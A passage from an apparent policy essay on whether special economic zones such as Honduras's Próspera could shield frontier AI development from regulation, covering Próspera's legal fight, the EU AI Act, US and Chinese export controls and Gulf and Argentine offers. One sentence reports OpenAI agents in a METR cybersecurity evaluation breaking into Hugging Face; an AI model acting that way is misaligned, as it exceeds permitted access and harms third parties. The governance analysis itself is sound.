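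Policyholders join the association that owns Próspera's insurer, so it isn't a pure captive. But an insurer with only $20,000 at stake has no reason to pay for a serious evaluation of a frontier model, and cover of $500,000 would hardly change that. The system makes much more sense for a clinic, where $500,000 might cover the harm to an injured patient.

### What has moved in

On 30 August 2024 Próspera had 79 full-time residents, according to its own count. Another 443 people were e-residents, 1,271 held a free, limited form of e-residency, and 230 companies and other legal entities had registered. Próspera claims nearly 4,000 jobs, most of which must have gone to people who live outside the zone. Landowners had put about 1,000 acres under the zone's rules by January 2022. By October 2025 Honduras Próspera had raised more than $166 million.

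A handful of businesses run clinical trials in Próspera, and others offer drone deliveries, robotic manufacturing, medical care, schooling and hotels. Próspera's description of its businesses mentions no AI developer. This is unsurprising given the rules, since a clinic gains an alternative to its usual regulator, while an AI lab has little regulation to escape. A frontier lab would also need far more infrastructure. The data-centre campus planned for Paducah would cost about 600 times what Próspera has raised.

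### How Honduras created the zones and then voided them

Honduras first tried a version of Romer's charter city. Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow "special development regions", and opponents filed more than 50 legal challenges. In October 2012 the Supreme Court struck the scheme down for violating national sovereignty and the constitutional form of government. In December Congress began proceedings that removed the four constitutional judges who had sided with the challengers. It passed a new amendment in January 2013 and a statute creating the ZEDEs eight months later.

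Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which sides with the opponents, describes the removals as a coup by legal means and the ZEDEs as essentially the same scheme as before. Honduras Próspera emphasises that the Supreme Court upheld the new framework in 2014, but that ruling is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Congress had just removed the judges who objected to the previous version.

CAMP approved Próspera in December 2017. On 9 March 2021 the state signed a legal stability agreement with the company, and the two sides amended it on 18 November. Ten days later, voters elected Xiomara Castro president on a platform that included repealing the zones.

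Her allies in Congress published a decree on 21 April 2022 to remove the zones from the constitution and another on 26 April to repeal the statute, according to the chronology in ICSID's *Decision on Preliminary Objections under Article 10.20.5 of CAFTA-DR* (2025). The repeal took effect at once. The constitutional change needed a second vote in the next legislative session, and Congress never ratified it, so for two years the constitution allowed zones that no statute governed. Próspera kept operating, arguing that the repealed law still protected existing investors.

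On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole framework unconstitutional from the beginning. Próspera had said on its website that no such ruling could apply retroactively. The company calls the retroactive effect unprecedented and says that Castro's government had packed the court, with a member of her extended family presiding. Each side has now won a ruling from a court that its opponents say its allies had reshaped.

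### The price of repeal

Honduras Próspera and two affiliates had already filed an investor-state arbitration claim in December 2022 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. In this kind of arbitration, a foreign investor sues a state before a private tribunal under a treaty. The companies rely mainly on CAFTA-DR, the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic.

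The investors claim a right to 50 years of unchanged rules. The 2013 statute guaranteed them at least ten years of protection after any repeal. Honduras then signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years. CAFTA-DR entitles US investors to treatment as good as Honduras gives investors from other countries, so the company argues that it should get the 50 years promised to Kuwaitis. It adds that its own stability agreement guarantees the same period. It also accuses Honduras of unfair treatment and, if Honduras regards the company's rights as extinct, of expropriation.

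The investors originally sought up to $10.7 billion, but now want $1.63 billion if Honduras won't restore their rights (Mealey's, *Island City Investors Want Honduras To ‘See Reason’ Or Pay $1.63 Billion*, 2026). *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* (Simson, 2026) also reported the cut. Even so, IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) put the dispute at $10.8 billion in April, and El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) still had $10.7 billion in its headline in June. The similar figure in the investors' filing, $10.6 billion, is their experts' estimate of what the whole business plan would have been worth.

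Honduras first argued that the investors should have gone to its own courts before an international tribunal. That argument rested on legislation from 1988, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*. The tribunal rejected it in February 2025. Honduras then raised six more objections and asked for a separate hearing on them. Two go to the heart of the case:

- CAFTA-DR lets a state protect its essential security interests, which Honduras says takes the treaty claims out of the tribunal's hands.
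- Honduras says nobody lawfully established Próspera in the first place, so the investors have no lawful investment to protect.

The tribunal refused the separate hearing in March 2026 because both objections overlapped too much with the rest of the case (ICSID, *Procedural Order No 6*, 2026). It has not yet decided whether either objection is valid.

Castro withdrew Honduras from ICSID with effect from 25 August 2024 (ICSID, 2024), but the withdrawal did not stop the case already under way. Her conservative successor, Nasry Asfura, took office in late January 2026 (LatinNews, 2026) and signed the ICSID Convention again in March. Honduras ratified it in July, and membership took effect on 16 August (ICSID, 2026).

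Honduras rejoined the arbitration centre, but the zones were still legally void in September, according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026). That month Próspera swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, had been considering talks with the zone, according to *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (Lopez, 2026). Instead he filed a criminal complaint for treason and usurpation of public functions against the new prosecutor, Alberto Hernández Franks, and a second man, Jorge Colindres, as Quintero (2026) reported in *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*. Próspera responded by proposing talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Quintero also reported that the arbitrators planned to inspect the investments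 in Roatán and La Ceiba in October.

Honduras has never forced the zone to close. But an AI company that moved there now would rely on rules that the country's highest court regards as void, and it's unclear who could lawfully approve new ones.

### Who can hold the zone to account

The historian Quinn Slobodian argues in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) that many free-market radicals like zones because zones put economic decisions beyond the reach of voters. In *Adventure Capitalism* (2022), another historian, Raymond Craib, traces earlier attempts to found libertarian territories. Many founders chose islands in the Pacific and Caribbean during decolonisation, and Craib stresses what their freedom would have taken from the people already living there. Honduran opponents of Próspera similarly complain that the state gave away sovereignty that belonged to the public.

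Próspera's residents elect two of the nine council members. Landowners elect another two, with one vote per square metre, so an owner of one hectare has 10,000 votes. Once the population is dense enough, residents will take over the landowners' seats and nominate the Technical Secretary, which would give them a majority. CAMP was supposed to appoint an ombudsman when the zone reached 1,000 residents. The zone had 79 residents in 2024, far short of either threshold. Residents can't amend the charter by referendum until after 2054.

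Próspera replies that its residents have consented more clearly than the citizens of any ordinary state. Every resident must sign an "Agreement of Coexistence", and anyone who dislikes the terms can stay away. This argument is good for an entrepreneur who comes to open a clinic, but much weaker for people in Crawfish Rock, the neighbouring village, who live beside the zone whether or not they sign. Other Hondurans have not signed away their right to change the country's laws either.

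Próspera also cites a September 2023 survey of 1,583 Hondurans, in which 62 percent thought the zone was good for the country and fewer than 1 percent considered repeal a major priority. The survey is evidence that most Hondurans don't hate the zone, but people with more urgent worries than a law can still want their representatives to be free to repeal it.

The investors have a stronger argument in the state's promises. By their account, Honduran officials approached the company's founder, Erick Brimen, in 2016 and spent months persuading him to invest. The government then approved the zone and put its guarantees in writing. A state owes something to investors it invited if it later declares that their rights never existed.

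It is harder to say how much Honduras owes. The claim is about ten times everything the company has raised, or roughly $150 for every person in Honduras. Repaying what investors spent would largely honour the promise. Paying them for the future profits of a city that was never finished would let one government make it very expensive for later voters to reverse its decision. The investors also knew, or should have known, that the Supreme Court had struck down a very similar scheme five years before Próspera began.

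Fixing the rules for fifty years would be riskier for AI than for a port or a hotel. If Honduras passed a national AI law and applied it inside a protected zone, investors could bring the same kind of claim. The tribunal's eventual ruling on the security defence matters beyond this case because a government trying to stop a dangerous AI project in a zone would probably need that defence.

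## Whether a zone can put AI development beyond other states' law

Próspera's long dispute has been with one government, but a frontier AI developer has to deal with several, and a zone can make a deal with only one of them. Moving to a zone changes only where the developer works. States can also regulate it through the places where people buy or use its model, the nationality of the company and its staff, and the suppliers of its chips and cloud services.

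### One developer and the laws that follow it

Suppose an American company opens a subsidiary in a zone like Próspera, ships in Nvidia chips and trains a frontier model there. It then sells access online to customers in Germany and the United States.

While it trains the model, the company must follow the zone's rules and any host-country laws that still apply there, such as Honduran criminal law in Próspera. It gains less from this than it might expect, because it would need no licence to train the model in California, and Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Under the Act, a lab in Berlin has nearly the same freedom at this stage as a lab in the zone.

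A developer in the zone loses that freedom once it has a customer in Germany, because the EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to Freshfields, the Act also gives foreign developers' "authorised representatives" in the EU a formal role, so that European regulators have somebody nearby to deal with. Some of the duties apply to work done in the zone. The developer has to document how it trained the model, and the Act's preamble says that developers must respect EU copyright rules regardless of where the training took place. The company can't avoid the Act by keeping an AI system in the zone and sending only the results to Germany, because Article 2 also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU.

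In the United States, the California and New York laws still apply, and an injured customer can sue at home. A foreign company with no American assets might ignore a US judgment, but this company has an American parent.

The company could instead give up a market, but it doesn't need a zone to do that. In 2024 Meta, which is based in California, withheld some of its Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

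US export controls apply to the company and its staff wherever they work. The controls cover technology as well as goods, and showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If the US government decided to control the model, the parent company might need a licence before its Honduran engineers could work on it.

The company also needs suppliers. The US government can refuse to license exports of advanced chips or attach conditions to the licence. Renting chips through the cloud doesn't remove the problem, since the largest cloud companies are American. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, for example, used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips on Amazon's cloud to train its Falcon 180B model in 2023.

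It is less clear whether export law covers remote use of a computer or model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

### Models that nobody sells

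Rules tied to a market are much weaker if the developer sells nothing. A company could keep its model in the zone and use it to write software, trade shares or design drugs. The EU's exclusion for pre-market development would cover much of that work. If the company later sold one of the drugs in Germany, lawyers could argue about whether a molecule counts as the "output" of an AI system. California's 2025 law on frontier models goes further than most by requiring large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

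A model can do harm far away even if it hasn't been sold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Open release creates a separate problem with enforcement. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy. The EU treats a free model as being on the market, so its law can still apply. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts many open-source AI systems, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models keep most of their duties even when the models are free. However, Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control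 once they publish the weights. A regulator could fine the lab or order it to stop offering the model, but copies already downloaded would remain.

American law on open models is weaker still. The Biden administration's short-lived AI export rule restricted the weights of powerful closed models but exempted public weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

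A zone would therefore be most useful to a developer that wanted to publish a dangerous model or keep one to itself. Even that developer would need chips, and governments can restrict access to them before it trains a model.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States" from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials believed that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

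Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. He describes the episode as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The letter was an "is-informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

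The legal basis was shaky. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither obviously supports a ban on every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer who types a prompt and reads the reply never sees the weights or the source code, so it's hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology. Commerce could answer that rivals can train their own models on a large number of replies, a technique called distillation. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

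Three days later, Commerce let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos. It withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government had restricted the models for 18 days without having to prove in court that it had the power to do so.

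A zone would not have protected Anthropic. The licence requirement covered exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it would have applied to a copy of the model on a server in Honduras. It would probably have disrupted an Anthropic lab there more than the one in San Francisco, because every Honduran engineer counted as a foreign national. The case is much weaker evidence about a developer with no American owners, staff or suppliers, which might have ignored the letter.

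On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). So a lab in Shenzhen could serve Honduran customers from China, but it might need permission to install a restricted model in a Honduran zone, even though Shenzhen is itself a special economic zone.

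The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, which leaves the same gap as in American law. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### The case against arbitrage, and the reply

AI governance researchers worry more about governments relaxing their rules to compete for the jobs and taxes that developers bring than about one rogue zone.

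Honduras has about 0.13 percent of the world's population. Suppose a careless lab there would cause $10 billion of expected harm, spread evenly across humanity. Hondurans would bear about $13 million of it, so a government that cared only about them would accept the lab in return for $50 million in wages and taxes. A neighbouring country might then offer looser rules to attract the next lab. Actual harm wouldn't be spread so evenly, but the country hosting a model used worldwide would usually bear a small share of it.

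Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a remedy modelled partly on civil aviation. An international body would certify jurisdictions, not individual companies, according to whether they enforced agreed standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

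If Honduras could lose its certificate because of one careless zone, every Honduran exporter that used local AI would have a reason to complain, and the national government would have a reason to inspect the zone. But the plan would work only if the biggest markets took part. Customs officers would also have to work out which products relied on uncertified AI, which is much harder than recognising an airline. An import ban would have little effect on a lab that sold nothing, though a ban on exporting chips to it would still hurt.

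A later, more practical proposal is to enlist the companies that rent out computing power. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Trager, argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments could have these companies verify their large customers' identities, record their usage, and cut off those who break the rules. That would reach a lab in a zone even if it never released a model. Controls on chip sales would still matter, because a lab that owned its chips could avoid these checks.

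Opponents reply that strict rules drive work away too. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* warns that broad restrictions may produce the arbitrage that regulators worry about, and leave them knowing less about where models are going. Allies that find US policy unpredictable may start to develop AI without American help.

The June letter made that warning more plausible, since foreign customers lost access to two models overnight. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the episode turned a nominally voluntary US framework into de facto licensing. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published that framework in October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A developer might prefer a strict published rule to an unpublished framework.

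A related essay in Lawfare argues that Chinese labs had narrowed the gap with American ones after three years of US chip restrictions. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. They would probably have won many of these users without any controls, though, because they are cheap. The figures show that denying chips to a large country doesn't stop it from building competitive AI, but a zone with no chip industry and few engineers is in a much weaker position.

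Small states also have a complaint about fairness, because the United States, the European Union and China write the rules that matter most, and Hondurans can't vote in any of them. A poor country might reasonably accept risks that a rich one would refuse. That's a good reason to let it decide about a data centre's noise or water use, but not to let it accept the risk of a cyberattack on hospitals in other countries. Giving small states a vote on the international standards would answer their complaint better than exempting them.

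### Countries that court AI developers

Some governments offer AI companies deregulation across the whole country instead of in a zone. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised them the world's "most attractive" legal and tax framework in a June 2026 article for the Financial Times, according to ABC Color's *Milei ofrece desregulación y baja fiscalidad para el sector de la IA* (2026). In October he told the US Chamber of Commerce, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence."

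Milei's tax offer is more concrete than his legal one. He wants to cut corporate income tax from 25 to 15 percent for projects of at least $1 billion in AI and other emerging industries. The Senate had not approved the cut as of early November, according to ABC News' *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026). Milei's promise on regulation requires no new law, so a later Congress can break it by passing one. Romer wanted a foreign guarantor to solve this credibility problem.

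Neither offer has brought Argentina much so far. The best-known project is Stargate Argentina, a Patagonian data centre of up to 500 megawatts that could cost up to $25 billion. OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent in October 2025. Nearly a year later, there was no known investment decision and construction had not begun, according to AgendAR's *La IA y la Argentina* (2026). Green Capital, a Polish energy company, plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but has no customer yet. Pampa Energía, an Argentine power company, has offered to supply another data centre with gas-fired electricity and is looking for a developer.

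These companies talk mostly about wind, gas, cold weather and empty land. ABC News reports that Argentina still lags behind its neighbours as a data-centre hub, even though legislators in Brazil and Chile have spent years working on broad AI laws. AgendAR argues that successful hubs offer reliable power, grid connections, quick permits and long contracts with an identifiable partner. A lack of AI rules seems to attract companies much less than these do.

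Saudi Arabia has proposed something close to the reverse of a lawless zone. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would allow data embassies on Saudi soil, under foreign law. It describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub would serve one foreign government, under that country's law and an agreement between the two states.
- An extended hub would belong to an operator that serves its own customers under the law of a foreign country that has made an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
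- A virtual hub would belong to a service provider in Saudi Arabia, with the law of a designated foreign state governing the customers' content. That state's courts could issue orders about the content, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce them.

A French company that stored its data in such a hub could keep the protection of French law, but it would still have to obey that law. The arrangement is meant to reassure customers who distrust Saudi courts, so a foreign state with no rules would be a poor choice of partner. The Saudi communications regulator put the draft out for consultation in April 2025, but the kingdom has not enacted it, so nobody can rely on it yet.

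One Gulf zone, the Dubai International Financial Centre, has even added rules on AI. In 2023 it adopted a regulation on how autonomous systems may use personal data, which requires companies in the zone to tell people when they use such a system. A financial centre needs banks and their clients to trust it, so it can gain from having more rules than the country around it.

The United Arab Emirates shows how much a host may have to promise to get chips. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would operate. The Emirates promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones to keep the chips from ending up elsewhere. It also promised to invest in US data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to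 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements. A smaller, poorer zone would find it even harder to refuse such terms.

No developer is known to have trained a frontier model in a zone to avoid regulation. One that did might try to keep it secret, but it would have trouble hiding the chips and the power supply.
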